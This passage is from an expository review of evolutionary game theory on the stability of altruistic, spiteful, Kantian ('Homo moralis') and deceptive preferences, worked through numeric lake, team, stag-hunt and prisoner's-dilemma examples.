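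If owners instead chose how much weight their managers put on the rival firm's profit, both would choose −0.2. As in the evolutionary case, the stable weight is the one that earns the most against a partner with that same weight. Owners reach this weight by looking ahead, while selection reaches it because individuals with other weights leave fewer offspring.

Firms that compete by setting prices correspond to the team, with k positive, because a high price at one firm makes a high price at the other more profitable. Each owner therefore wants a manager who competes less aggressively with the rival. Consistent with this, Fershtman and Judd found that owners who compete on price discourage their managers from pursuing sales. With k = 1/2, the stable weight of 1/3 raises prices from 6.67 to 7.5. The higher prices benefit both firms at the expense of their customers, whose losses the payoffs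 don't include.

Both versions work only if the other side knows the goal. An owner could show the rival one contract and secretly sign another with the manager, and a rival who suspected this would have no reason to back off. An inherited preference is harder to change, so it is a better commitment than a contract, provided the partner can detect it.

### Why pure self-interest is almost never stable

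Heifetz and colleagues published the most general result of this kind in 2007. In their model, each individual acts to maximise its payoff plus a distortion, whose size and direction depend on an inherited number. The distortion could be care, spite, overconfidence or a liking for work. Actions vary continuously, as effort does, and all the functions are smooth. Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some amount of distortion benefits its bearer.

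The lake example with small weights illustrated the reason. A population will therefore not converge to payoff-maximizing behavior whenever types with higher payoffs increase faster than types with lower payoffs, as they do under genetic inheritance and imitation of successful people.

The claim includes "almost" because there are real exceptions. The monkeys that add the payoffs in the food game are one, with a stable weight of exactly zero, but even there a small joint bonus moved the weight to 0.07. Such exceptions are possible but unlikely, because a small change to the game can remove them.

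The theorem rules out pure self-interest as the end point, but it doesn't give the direction or size of the distortion, and the size can be tiny. Among selfish residents, the most any mutant can earn is 16.07 on the lake and 44.64 in the team, both less than half a per cent above what residents earn. In a small population, luck could easily matter more than this advantage.

### Does the answer depend on which preferences can arise?

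The worry is that these results depend on which preferences the modeller allows. Bester and Güth found that selfishness evolves in the lake example because their model excluded spite. Models that allow spite have the same problem, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose individuals inherit a liking for effort, a fixed reward for each unit of work, instead of a weight on the partner's payoff. This has the same effect as Vickers's sales bonus. The table compares payoffs in the stable populations.

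| What individuals inherit | Team effort | Shared lake |
|---|---|---|
| The effort itself | 44.44 | 16.00 |
| A liking for effort | 46.28 | 15.51 |
| A weight on the partner's payoff | 46.88 | 15.63 |

The change is in the same direction for both kinds of preference, but its size and the motives differ. Selection favours a liking for effort in both settings, so the hard worker who helps the team and the one who harms others on the lake could have the same kind of preference.

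Evolved negotiation rules are harder to represent as a weight on the partner's payoff. In McNamara and colleagues' models, individuals inherit both the base level and the slope of their response to a partner, but the weight changes only the slope. In the lake example, the base level is 5 whatever the weight.

If the base can evolve as well, there is no longer a single answer. For every slope there is some base at which no mutant can do better than the residents. Three of these rules on the lake are:

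| Slope | Base | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 4.17 | 15.63 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16.00 |
| +0.5 | 1.82 | 3.64 | 16.53 |

The top row is the stable spiteful fisher. The bottom row is a fisher who works harder when its partner works harder and eases off when its partner eases off. In a population of such fishers, anyone who overfishes provokes more fishing from its partner, so each fisher does better by holding back, and everyone is better off than selfish fishers would be. Spite disappears even though the payoffs are the same and the actions are still substitutes. The claim that shared resources lead to spite therefore also assumes that nobody inherits a disposition to match what others do. On the lake, a weight on the partner's payoff can't produce that disposition unless the weight is below −1.

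Alger's reply to this kind of objection is that preferences are more plausible than response rules as inherited traits. A response rule describes behaviour in one game, whereas a preference arises from emotions, hormones and reasoning and guides its bearer even in completely new situations. Alger also expects physiology to limit which preferences are possible, and suggests that neurobiology might shorten the list. Both points seem to me good reasons to favour preferences over rules, but neither excludes matching, since people clearly have a taste for reciprocity. Alger names reciprocity among the motives whose evolutionary stability still needs study.

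### When there are only two choices

Fishers can adjust their effort by small amounts, but in many interactions individuals can only help or not help. Heifetz and colleagues' theorem does not cover these cases, because a slight bias that leaves the choice unchanged brings no reaction from the partner. Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated such cases in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, with populations of 10,000 individuals. These individuals began as purely selfish, inherited the weight they put on their partner's payoff, and knew each other's weights.

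In their prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator nothing. Let two cooperators earn 4.5 each. In terms of α, individuals then fall into three types:

- Below 0.11, they always defect.
- Between 0.11 and 0.25, they are willing to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.
- Above 0.25, they always cooperate.

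The population remains a changing mixture of types and never settles on a single stable weight on others' payoffs. Unconditional cooperators earn 4.5 from each other, but a defector among them earns 5, so defectors spread. Conditional cooperators then replace the defectors, because they give defectors nothing and do well when they meet a more generous partner. But two conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other. In the middle of their range, each cooperates only half the time, and they earn about 2.6. An unconditional cooperator earns 4.5 from the same partners, so unconditional cooperators return and the cycle starts again.

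Cooperation evolved only when the reward for mutual cooperation was above 4, and the sign rule explains this threshold. At a reward of 4.5, cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by 0.5 if its partner cooperates and by 1 if its partner defects. The loss is smaller when the partner cooperates, so the actions are complements. At a reward of 3, the losses are 2 and 1, so the actions are substitutes and defectors take over.

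The snowdrift game seems to break the sign rule. A lone cooperator still earns something, say 1, while two defectors earn nothing, so each player does best by doing the opposite of their partner. The actions are substitutes, yet Salahshour and Couzin found that care evolved, up to the threshold of unconditional cooperation. The sign rule assumes one equilibrium per pair, but pairs in this game can have three. Salahshour and Couzin assumed that partners settle on the one where both choose at random. There, each partner's chance of cooperating depends on the other's preferences, and partners cooperate more with a more caring individual. When they assumed instead that one partner cooperates and the other defects, the population evolved to consist of individuals who split the roles that way.

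Salahshour and Couzin, like Bester and Güth, only allowed weights between selfishness and complete altruism. Excluding negative weights matters a good deal in the snowdrift game. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5. A mutant with a weight below −0.2 would defect whatever its partner did. The caring residents would still cooperate with it, because they prefer cooperating alone to mutual defection. The mutant would then earn 5, while residents earn about 4 from each other.

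## Partners who cannot see each other's preferences

Every case so far has assumed that partners know each other's preferences, or adjust to each other for long enough to act as if they did. Many encounters are too short for such adjustment, as when two strangers trade once or two animals meet once over a carcass.

In the lake example, spite loses its whole advantage when partners cannot see each other's preferences. The mutant with a weight of −1/2 did better than selfish fishers only because its partner recognised it and cut back. A partner that can't tell it from an ordinary fisher stays at an effort of 4. The mutant then prefers an effort of 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish fishers earn.

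Caring about a partner's payoff does no better when the partner cannot see it. In the team with k = 1/2, where selfish partners each work 6.67, a mutant that puts a weight of +0.1 on its partner's payoff works 6.83. Its partner still works 6.67, so the mutant earns 44.42 instead of 44.44. The damage is worse in the food game. If the monkeys exchange food only once, a selfish monkey's partner has no chance to stop giving, so selfishness spreads and the exchange dies out.

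### Why selfishness is stable

Economists call this a game of incomplete information. People know how common each preference is in the population, but not which one their partner has. Each person therefore takes the same action with every partner, whichever does best on average by their own preferences. If everyone does this at once, the population is at a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

When partners cannot see each other's preferences, no other preference can outperform selfishness in a large, well-mixed population. Everyone draws partners from the same pool, so a given action earns the same on average whoever takes it. Selfish individuals choose the action with the highest average payoff, so a mutant with some other preference either chooses an equally good action and ties with them, or chooses a worse one and earns less.

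This holds even when mutants are common. Suppose a tenth of the fishers are spiteful, with the weight of −1/2. The average partner now fishes harder, so selfish fishers fish less, 3.99 instead of 4. Everyone benefits from that, spiteful or not, whereas when partners could see each other's preferences, only the mutant benefited from its partner fishing less. The selfish fishers earn 15.92 and the spiteful ones 15.66.

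Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, proved a general version in which individuals may interact in groups larger than two. They found that if the society forms many such groups, selfish preferences are locally stable in essentially any standard setting, meaning that a small number of people with other preferences cannot displace them. In a large set of settings, selfish preferences also take over from any starting mixture.

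Ely and Yilankaya's *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* shows that if selection acts on the fitness people get from their actions, the population's overall behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness. People may have many different preferences, but together they act as fitness-maximisers would.

This result is weaker than saying that everybody becomes selfish, because selection removes a caring motive only if the motive changes what its bearer does. A fisher who wants only to put in an effort of exactly 4 does just as well on this lake as a selfish one. Alger's statement of the theorem therefore excludes "behavioural alikes", preferences that could lead to an action that a selfish individual would also be willing to take.

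The theorem also assumes that payoffs and preferences are continuous and that individuals can choose any action between two available ones. Alger uses the stag hunt to show why these assumptions are needed. Each of two hunters goes for a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 1. A stag is worth R > 1 to each hunter, but only if both go for it.

Let R be 2, and let the residents enjoy killing stags so much that a stag feels like 4. Suppose they can go for the stag only with a chance of 0, 1/4 or 1. A chance of 1/4 is then an equilibrium, because a 1/4 chance of something that feels like 4 is as good as a certain hare. If even a few stag-haters enter the population, 1/4 is no longer an equilibrium and the residents have to jump to 0 or 1. Payoffs before the invasion are then a poor guide to payoffs after it. If hunters can choose any chance at all, the residents move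 to slightly more than 1/4.

### Small populations

Residents and mutants draw partners from slightly different pools, because nobody meets itself. In a population of ten with one mutant, each resident meets the mutant a ninth of the time, while the mutant meets only residents. The residents respond to the mutant's presence, so all of the mutant's partners have responded to it.

In a population of nine selfish fishers and one mutant with a weight of −0.1, the selfish fishers ease off a little, to 3.998, and earn 15.98 on average. The mutant fishes 4.10 and earns 15.99. Both earn less than the 16 that everyone earned before the mutant appeared. The mutant harms itself but harms the others slightly more, which is enough for it to spread in a population this small.

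The same mutant loses once the population has more than about 20 members, because each resident then meets the mutant too rarely to change its own fishing much. Alger notes that in many games payoff-maximisers are no longer stable in small populations, whereas Ok and Vega-Redondo's result applies to finite populations that are large enough. Small groups are not unusual among animals or early humans, so this exception matters more than the theorems might suggest.

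### Partners who sometimes see

Most real cases lie somewhere between full knowledge and none. Suppose an individual sees its partner's preferences with probability p, and nobody can tell whether the partner has seen theirs. With full knowledge the stable weight equals ρ, the strength of the partner's response. A partner who responds only when it has seen whom it is dealing with responds at the rate pρ on average, so the stable weight becomes

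α = pρ.

In Bester and Güth's game, ρ = k(1 + α)/2, so the stable weight is α = pk/(2 − pk). The table gives this weight for the team (k = 1/2) and the lake (k = −1/2).

| Chance of seeing the partner's preferences | Stable weight, team | Payoff, team | Stable weight, lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.44 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 44.63 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 45.50 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 46.88 | −0.20 |

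Care and spite both shrink roughly in proportion to p, with no threshold below which care disappears. Selection for care weakens faster. At p = 0.1, a mutant among selfish teammates can gain at most about 0.002 on top of their payoff of 44.44, so in any population of ordinary size luck would probably matter more than selection.

When there are only a few possible actions, the outcome depends on what kind of information partners get about each other's preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied such games in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When preferences are hidden, a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by switching to any other action, is stable. They found that it may become unstable if individuals sometimes see a partner's preferences clearly, even very rarely.

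In a prisoner's dilemma where helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, defection by everyone is a strict equilibrium. A few mutants could enter this population who help only when they clearly see that their partner is also a mutant, which happens with probability p when two mutants meet. They defect against residents and earn nothing, the same as residents do, but they earn 2p on average when they meet each other. This gives them an advantage for any p above zero, though only in meetings between two mutants, which are rare.

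*A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo 2017) showed that this depends on a clear glimpse of the partner's preferences. If the signal reveals almost nothing about them, all strict equilibria stay stable, no matter how often individuals receive it. In the example, a mutant relying on a faint hint would help residents nearly as often as fellow mutants. It loses 1 each time it helps a resident and gets nothing back, and while mutants are rare almost every partner is a resident. Occasionally seeing a partner's preferences reliably can therefore do more for cooperation than always receiving a vague signal.

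### Paying to find out

People can often learn what a partner is like, but it takes time or effort. If honest people and cheats looked exactly alike, cheats would win, and if anyone could tell them apart at a glance, honest people would deal only with each other and cheats would die out. Frank's argument about the blush in *Passions within Reason* (1988) covers the case in between, where people can tell them apart with some effort.

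When two people enter a joint venture, they earn 4 each if both are cooperators and 2 each if both are cheats. If a cheat is paired with a cooperator, the cheat earns 6 and the cooperator earns nothing. A cooperator can spend 1 to examine candidates closely enough to be sure of working with another cooperator, which leaves 3. A cooperator who doesn't examine candidates can expect to earn 4c, where c is the share of cooperators in the population. Examining candidates is therefore worthwhile only when c is below three quarters.

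When cooperators make up less than about three quarters of the population, they scrutinize potential partners and earn 3, while cheats are left with each other and earn 2, so cooperators become more common. Above that share, cooperators stop scrutinizing partners. A cheat then earns 2 more than a cooperator, and cheats become more common. The population therefore settles at about three quarters cooperators. If scrutiny lowers a cooperator's payoff by C rather than 1, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − C/4. Cooperation collapses if C reaches 2, since cooperators who scrutinize partners then do no better than cheats do among themselves. Some cheats always remain, because cooperators have no reason to scrutinize partners when cheats are very rare.

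Güth and Kliemt got a less hopeful result from a trust game. The first player can refuse to deal, in which case both earn 2, or trust the second player. The second player can reward this trust, so that both earn 4, or exploit it, which gives the second player 6 and the first nothing. Some individuals inherit a conscience strong enough to make exploitation unattractive. (The payoffs match those in Frank's venture, for ease of comparison.)

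If second players' consciences are visible, the trustworthy earn 4 and the rest earn 2, so conscience spreads. If they are hidden, a first player does best to trust whenever more than half of the population is trustworthy. Exploiters then earn 6 while the trustworthy earn 4, so the share of trustworthy players falls. Once it drops below half, first players stop trusting and everyone earns 2. Conscience then has no effect on payoffs, and its frequency drifts.

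Suppose now that the first player can give up 0.4 units of payoff to learn the second player's type. Checking is worthwhile when between 20 and 80 per cent of the population is trustworthy. In that range, first players check and the trustworthy earn twice as much as exploiters, so the trustworthy share rises to 80 per cent. Above 80 per cent, trusting without checking is good enough. Below 20 per cent, the chance of finding a trustworthy partner is too small to justify checking, so nobody checks and the trustworthy gain no advantage. If checking reduces the first player's payoff by more than 1, nobody ever checks.

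Conscience can thus persist in the trust game with costly detection, but it has trouble spreading when it is rare. In Frank's model, cooperators can keep looking until they find each other, however few they are. In the trust game, players are paired at random, and a trustworthy individual depends on the first player finding it worthwhile to check. Whether conscience could spread from a handful of people therefore depends on how freely they could choose their partners. Both models also assume that cheats can't fake the signs of honesty.

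### When like meets like

Sorting undermines selfishness in a different way, because mutants and residents no longer draw partners from the same pool. Let r be the probability that a rare mutant's partner carries the same trait. Residents still meet almost nobody but residents. If residents all do x and a mutant does z, the mutant earns on average

(1 − r)·w(z, x) + r·w(z, z).

With probability 1 − r it faces a resident, and with probability r it faces a copy of itself doing the same thing.

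On the lake with r = 1/4, selfish residents who fish at an effort of 4 earn 16. A mutant that fishes at 3.78 earns 16.06 on average, because a quarter of the time it shares the lake with someone equally restrained. The mutant has this advantage even when partners cannot see each other's preferences.

A population is safe only if its own action x is the best possible choice of z in this expression. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found the preference that guarantees this. Let each resident act to maximise

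u(x, y) = (1 − r)·w(x, y) + r·w(x, x),

where x is its own action and y its partner's. When two such residents have settled on an action, each has chosen the one that maximises exactly what a rare mutant would earn against them. A mutant that acts differently can only earn less, so the residents have already done whatever a successful invader would have done.

Alger and Weibull call such individuals *Homo moralis*, and the weight on w(x, x) their degree of morality. An individual with a weight of 0 is selfish, and one with a weight of 1 does what would be best if everyone did the same, which recalls Kant's rule to act only on principles that one could will to be universal laws. The stable weight is r. Alger and Weibull derived this form while allowing any continuous preference function, so the result does not depend on a modeller's list of possible preferences, as it did in the models with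 known preferences.

The term w(x, x) is the payoff the individual *itself* would get if its partner did the same thing. The partner's payoff doesn't appear in the preferences of *Homo moralis*. Alger points out that an altruist is happier when its partner is better off, whereas *Homo moralis* is indifferent to how the partner fares.

The two motives can still produce the same behaviour. In the team with r = 1/4, an altruist with α = 1/4 works 5 + 0.31y when its partner works y, and *Homo moralis* works 5.71 + 0.21y. *Homo moralis* reacts less to its partner, and with a weight of 1 it wouldn't react at all. But a pair of either type settles at 7.27 each. On the lake, both types of pair settle at 3.81 and earn 16.33, more than selfish fishers earn. Neither preference can displace the other in either game when preferences are hidden.

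The value of r depends on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate it for several cases in *Homo Moralis*, a longer version of the same paper. If children take their preferences from either parent at random, r is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings. If each child instead copies a parent with probability 0.8 and otherwise a random adult, r between full siblings drops to 0.32, because their upbringing makes them alike only if both copied a parent.

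Partners don't have to be kin for r to be above zero. If schools teach different business values, and a graduate goes into partnership with a former schoolmate 30 per cent of the time and with a random graduate otherwise, r is 0.3. In a society where a fraction of the young men move to another community before joining a hunting team, r is the fraction that stays. These calculations take the degree of sorting as given, though it can evolve too.

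Some sorting (r above zero) seems likely in most human societies. Alger and Weibull conclude that selfishness is then evolutionarily vulnerable whenever one's payoff depends on what the partner does. If the partner's action makes no difference, the right action is also the one that maximizes one's own payoff, so selfishness is not vulnerable at any r.

### The stag hunt

Altruism with α = r and *Homo moralis* differ in the stag hunt. Suppose R = 2, r = 1/4, and a hunter's partner goes for the stag with probability y. An altruist with α = 1/4 that goes for the stag expects 2y for itself. It also raises its partner's expected payoff by 2y, which it weights by 1/4. Going for the hare yields 1 for certain. The altruist is indifferent when 2y + 0.5y = 1, or y = 0.4.

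So there is an equilibrium at which every altruist goes for the stag 40 per cent of the time. On average each earns

2·0.4·0.4 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.92,

which is less than the 1 that they could all have had by hunting hares. Their concern for each other makes them willing to try for the stag at odds that don't justify it.

A rare mutant that always goes for the stag meets an altruist three quarters of the time and another mutant the rest. It earns 0.75·0.8 + 0.25·2 = 1.1 on average, and it spreads.

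*Homo moralis* with a weight of 1/4 never gets into this position. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability y, it values its own probability x of doing so at

1.5xy + 0.5x² + 1 − x.

Because of the x² term, this is always highest at one end of the range, so *Homo moralis* either always or never goes for the stag. When y = 0.4, it values the stag at 1.1 and the hare at 1, so it goes for the stag. The successful mutant earned the same 1.1 among the altruists.

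That leaves two equilibria, one where everyone hunts stag and earns 2 and one where everyone hunts hare and earns 1. Being moral in this sense doesn't guarantee the better one. In a population of hare hunters, a rare stag hunter meets another stag hunter a quarter of the time and earns only 0.5 on average. *Homo moralis* would be certain to give up hunting hare only if r were above 1/2.

The example is a weaker case against altruism than it first appears. Alger and Weibull require a stable preference to resist invasion at every equilibrium its bearers might reach, and the altruists' mixed equilibrium is fragile. If hunters expected others to hunt stag slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, they would all hunt stag, and if they expected it slightly less often, they would all hunt hares. A population could stay at this equilibrium only if that expectation held at 40 per cent. At the two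 more stable equilibria, altruists act just as *Homo moralis* does. The example does show that no general theorem can guarantee the stability of altruism in the way that Alger and Weibull's guarantees that of *Homo moralis*. Experimenters can also distinguish the two motives in people.

### Known and hidden preferences compared

*Homo moralis* came from a model in which partners cannot see each other's preferences, while the weights on a partner's payoff came mostly from models in which they can. *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions* (Alger and Lehmann, 2023) analyses one preference under both assumptions. Each individual inherits a weight between 0 and 1 on w(x, x), and pairs of neighbours have relatedness r.

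When preferences are hidden, the stable weight is r, as before. Earlier work had shown only that a population already at this weight would resist invaders. A newer result is that a population can also reach it by small steps, as long as individuals' actions have little effect on how related neighbours are.

When neighbours know each other's preferences, the response coefficient ρ comes back in. Suppose a mutant's preference makes it raise its effort by one unit when it faces a resident, who responds with ρ. When it faces another mutant, each raises its effort by one unit and also responds to the other, which makes 1 + ρ apiece. Averaged over both kinds of partner, the mutant's own effort rises by 1 + rρ and its partner's by r + ρ. At the stable weight the cost of the first equals the benefit of the second, so the weight is

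(r + ρ) / (1 + rρ).

It reduces to ρ with unrelated partners and to r with partners who don't respond. The table gives the stable weights for r = 1/4.

| | Hidden preferences | Known preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Team (k = 1/2) | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Efforts independent (k = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lake (k = −1/2) | 0.25 | 0 |

In the lake example, sorting favours restraint and the partner's response favours overfishing. These effects cancel exactly, so relatives who know each other well behave like selfish strangers. When partners know each other's preferences better, they therefore cooperate more in the team example but stop cooperating on the lake. In Alger and Lehmann's numerical example with r = 0.25, the weight on the partner's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.6 as actions change from substitutes to strong complements.

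The result for known preferences is less secure. Alger and Lehmann checked that the weights in their example are stable, but they found no general conditions that guarantee stability and could not rule out that a population would split into two types. In the later version of the paper, they also let individuals use one weight with their own type and another with everyone else, and several outcomes are then stable.

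It isn't obvious whether real families fit the case of known preferences or hidden ones. Alger suggests that the assumption of known preferences suits relatives well, since they watch each other for years, and speculates that generosity within families might vary with how people made their living. Whale hunting in the Arctic rewards joint effort, so it should have favoured more concern than relatedness alone would predict. Farming should have favoured less, because one person's work lowers the return on another's. But relatives who know only that they are related, such as siblings who grew up apart, fit the case of hidden preferences, where livelihood shouldn't matter.

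## Rivals that commit, recognise each other or deceive

In the models so far, individuals differ only in what they want, and each one honestly follows its preferences when adjusting to its partner's behaviour. But evolution could produce an individual that never adjusts, one that treats its own kind differently from everybody else, or one that lies about its preferences. Each of these can upset a population that is stable in the simpler models.

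### Fishers who never adjust

On the lake, two fishers with the stable weight of −0.2 settle at an effort of 4.17 and earn 15.63 each. If a mutant always fishes at 4.17, a resident responds with 4.17, so the mutant earns 15.63, as residents do with each other. Two such mutants also earn 15.63 each. The mutants can therefore become common by chance, like the monkey that always gives 0.187.

A resident responds to a fixed effort a with 5 − 0.2a, so the mutant's payoff is 7.5a − 0.9a². This payoff is highest at a = 4.17, so mutants with any other fixed effort do worse.

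In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton prove that the result from the lake example holds more generally. A population is *neutrally stable* if no rare mutant does better than the residents, though some may do equally well. When fixed types can arise, two kinds of population are neutrally stable. In one, individuals adjust to their partners and have the weight that was stable without fixed types. In the other, everybody always takes the action two selfish partners would settle on, which is an effort of 4 on the lake. Neither population is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because in each some mutant earns exactly as much as the residents.

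For the first population, the proof is that whatever effort a fixed type chooses, some mutant that adjusts its effort would settle at the same level against the same resident. So a population that can resist every other weight can also resist every fixed effort.

The table shows the payoff to the fisher in each row when it meets the fisher in each column.

| | Spiteful, adjusts (α = −0.2) | Always 4.17 | Selfish, adjusts | Always 4 |
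|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful, adjusts | 15.63 | 15.63 | 16.07 | 15.96 |
| Always 4.17 | 15.63 | 15.63 | 16.06 | 15.97 |
| Selfish, adjusts | 15.58 | 15.67 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Always 4 | 15.60 | 15.67 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

If those who always fish 4.17 become common among the spiteful fishers, a selfish fisher earns more than anyone else (15.67 against 15.63), because its partners no longer fish more when it fishes less. The population then moves to an effort of 4, where selfish fishers who adjust and fishers who always fish 4 earn the same. If chance makes those who adjust common, spite can invade again. A population could in principle repeat this cycle indefinitely.

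Even a few fixed types weaken selection for spite. Suppose a share s of partners never adjust their effort but fish as much as everyone else. The average response to a change in one's own effort is then (1 − s)ρ, and the stable weight shrinks to that value, as it did when partners only sometimes saw each other's preferences. If half of the partners never adjust, the stable weight in the lake example shrinks from −0.2 to −0.11.

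Caring has the same problem. In the team, partners with the stable weight of 1/3 each work 7.5 and earn 46.88, and someone who always works 7.5 does just as well among them. But a selfish individual earns 47.27 with a partner who always works 7.5, and 46.49 with a caring partner, who cuts back in response. Unconditional hard workers can therefore drift into a caring team and make it vulnerable to selfish individuals.

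Refusing to adjust can also be a defence, because spite benefits a fisher only if its partner responds by fishing less. Against somebody who always fishes 4, the spiteful fisher earns 15.96, less than the 16 it would earn by being selfish.

### The secret handshake

Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) describes a mutant that carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and looks for the same signal in its partner. It cooperates if it finds the signal and otherwise does whatever the residents do. Game theorists call this the secret handshake.

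In the stag hunt, residents who all hunt hares earn 1 each. A mutant paired with a resident also hunts hares and earns 1, but two mutants hunt a stag together and earn 2 each. The mutants never do worse than residents and sometimes do better, so they take over. Once everybody hunts stags, nobody gains by going back to hares.

According to Robson, a population playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can reach the better outcome temporarily but not permanently. Helping again costs 1 and gives the partner 3, so signallers help each other and earn 2, while defectors earn nothing. But after signallers have replaced the defectors, a mutant that shows the signal and never helps earns 3 from each partner, and cooperation collapses. If the same partners play repeatedly, the argument seems to imply that cooperation is eventually inevitable.

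If partners see each other's preferences, the preferences themselves can serve as the signal. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya used this idea in *Evolution of Preferences* and, unlike Bester and Güth, allowed individuals to inherit any preferences over the outcomes of the game. They proved that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible. An outcome is efficient here if the individuals couldn't all earn more by switching together to another common behaviour.

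The mutant in the proof is indifferent between all outcomes, so any action is optimal for it and can be part of a behavioural equilibrium. It can do what the residents do when it meets a resident, and take the efficient action when it meets another mutant.

On the lake, an indifferent mutant fishes 4.17 with a spiteful resident and earns 15.63, the same as the residents. Two indifferent mutants can fish 3.33 each and earn 16.67, so they spread. Indifferent mutants also spread in the caring team. One working with a resident works 7.5 and earns 46.88, the same as the residents, but two mutants can work 10 each and earn 50. The residents' care for each other doesn't protect them, because they still earn less than they could.

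The only weight that avoids this is α = 1, since partners who both maximise their joint payoff already behave efficiently. But α = 1 isn't stable either, because a selfish mutant with such a partner earns 51.02 instead of 50 in the team game and 18.37 instead of 16.67 in the lake game. So once every preference can arise, no weight on the partner's payoff is stable in either game.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) constructs a preference that applies to games with a finite number of actions. An individual with this preference is content to take the efficient action if its partner does, and would rather punish a partner who does anything else. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an individual helps only partners who also help. This is closer to reciprocity than to concern for the partner's welfare.

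Letting individuals choose their partners doesn't guarantee that a fixed weight on others' payoffs will succeed. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) compares selfish individuals with individuals who maximise the joint payoff, and neither type prevails in every game. Mixtures of the two preferences, which amount to weights between 0 and 1, can also fail to sustain efficient behaviour.

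The efficiency theorem doesn't show that handshakes will actually evolve, though. An indifferent fisher has no reason to fish 4.17 with a resident rather than some other amount, and if it happened to fish 6, it would earn 12.6 and soon disappear. Under the theorem, a population is unstable if mutants do better at even one of the equilibria they might reach with the residents. That is a sensible standard for stability, since residents can't choose which equilibrium it will be.

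The theorem also assumes that preferences concern only what the two partners do. Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics let preferences depend on the partner's type too, so an individual could prefer to treat its own type differently from other types. Any outcome that gives each individual more than it could guarantee for itself can then be stable, as Heller and Mohlin report the result. Inefficient outcomes can therefore be stable again, and presumably so can some spite.

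### Deceiving the partner

If preferences work as signals, individuals should benefit from faking them. The models of known preferences assume that faking is impossible, and the food game relied on monkeys adjusting their gifts honestly. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences.

In their model, each individual inherits a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication. Level 1 does not lower fitness, but each higher level lowers it more, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and learning to manipulate others leaves less time to learn anything else. When two individuals of different levels meet, the higher-level one deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner expect it to take any action. The partner then does what it likes best given that false expectation. If neither deceives the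 other, both see each other's preferences and settle at an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, residents who help only those who help earn 2 from each other. A deceiver who persuades a resident that it will help, and then doesn't, earns 3. If deception succeeds half of the time, the deceiver earns 2 otherwise, and the extra sophistication lowers fitness by 0.3, the deceiver averages 2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 and spreads. If the sophistication lowers fitness by 0.6, the deceiver averages only 1.9 and dies out.

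Heller and Mohlin call the cost divided by the probability of success the *effective cost of deception*, taking whichever level makes it lowest. In the example it was 0.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. They compare it with the deviation gain, which is the most an individual can gain by exploiting a partner who takes the efficient action (here 1). They prove two main results, which hold for all but exceptional games:

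- In any stable population, everybody behaves efficiently in every meeting.
- If the game has an action that can punish a partner, an efficient population can be stable if the deviation gain is no greater than the effective cost of deception. Otherwise there is no stable population at all.

The first result holds even when deception is easy, because two individuals at the same level can't deceive each other. If the most sophisticated residents behave inefficiently among themselves, a mutant at their level can behave efficiently with its own kind and copy the residents in every other meeting, so the secret handshake still works at that level. Once everybody takes the same efficient action, the ability to deceive brings no benefit but still lowers fitness, so a stable population consists entirely of individuals at level 1. Deceivers can easily invade such a population if the ability lowers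 their fitness only slightly. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that evolution then cycles between naive cooperators and populations in which liars and dupes live together.

If individuals choose from a finite list of efforts, the threshold is much higher in the team than on the lake. On the lake, someone whose partner fishes the efficient 3.33 does best to fish 4.17, which earns 17.36 instead of 16.67, a gain of 0.69. In the team, someone whose partner works the efficient 10 does best to work 7.5, which earns 56.25 instead of 50, a gain of 6.25. Deception would therefore have to reduce the deceiver's payoff by nine times as much to protect full cooperation in the team as to protect restraint on the lake.

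Deception can also use up most of what there is to gain. One of the exceptional games is rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population in which, for example, 99 per cent of individuals give up 1 unit of payoff to be able to outwit the rest. These sophisticated individuals beat the naive one per cent and tie with each other, while the naive nearly always lose. Everybody averages −0.99, though everybody would average 0 if nobody had the ability to outwit others.

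Deceivers in the model are probably more powerful than real ones. Their victims believe any story, even one about behaviour that nobody in the population has ever shown, and don't learn to discount such stories. Heller and Mohlin expect that their stable populations would remain stable if deception were weaker, which seems right, since liars would gain less.

The other simplification, that partners see each other's preferences perfectly in meetings without deception, matters more. When Heller and Mohlin let individuals see a partner's preferences with a probability even slightly below 1, games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable population, however large the fitness penalty for deception. Only efficient outcomes from which selfish individuals gain nothing by deviating, such as joint stag hunting, are secure.

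### The cost of a rule for every game

Fixed types and handshakers look strong partly because the models attach no fitness penalty to their abilities. DiGiovanni and colleagues include a penalty for using a strategy in the fitness calculation, and use this to argue that caring and spite can evolve.

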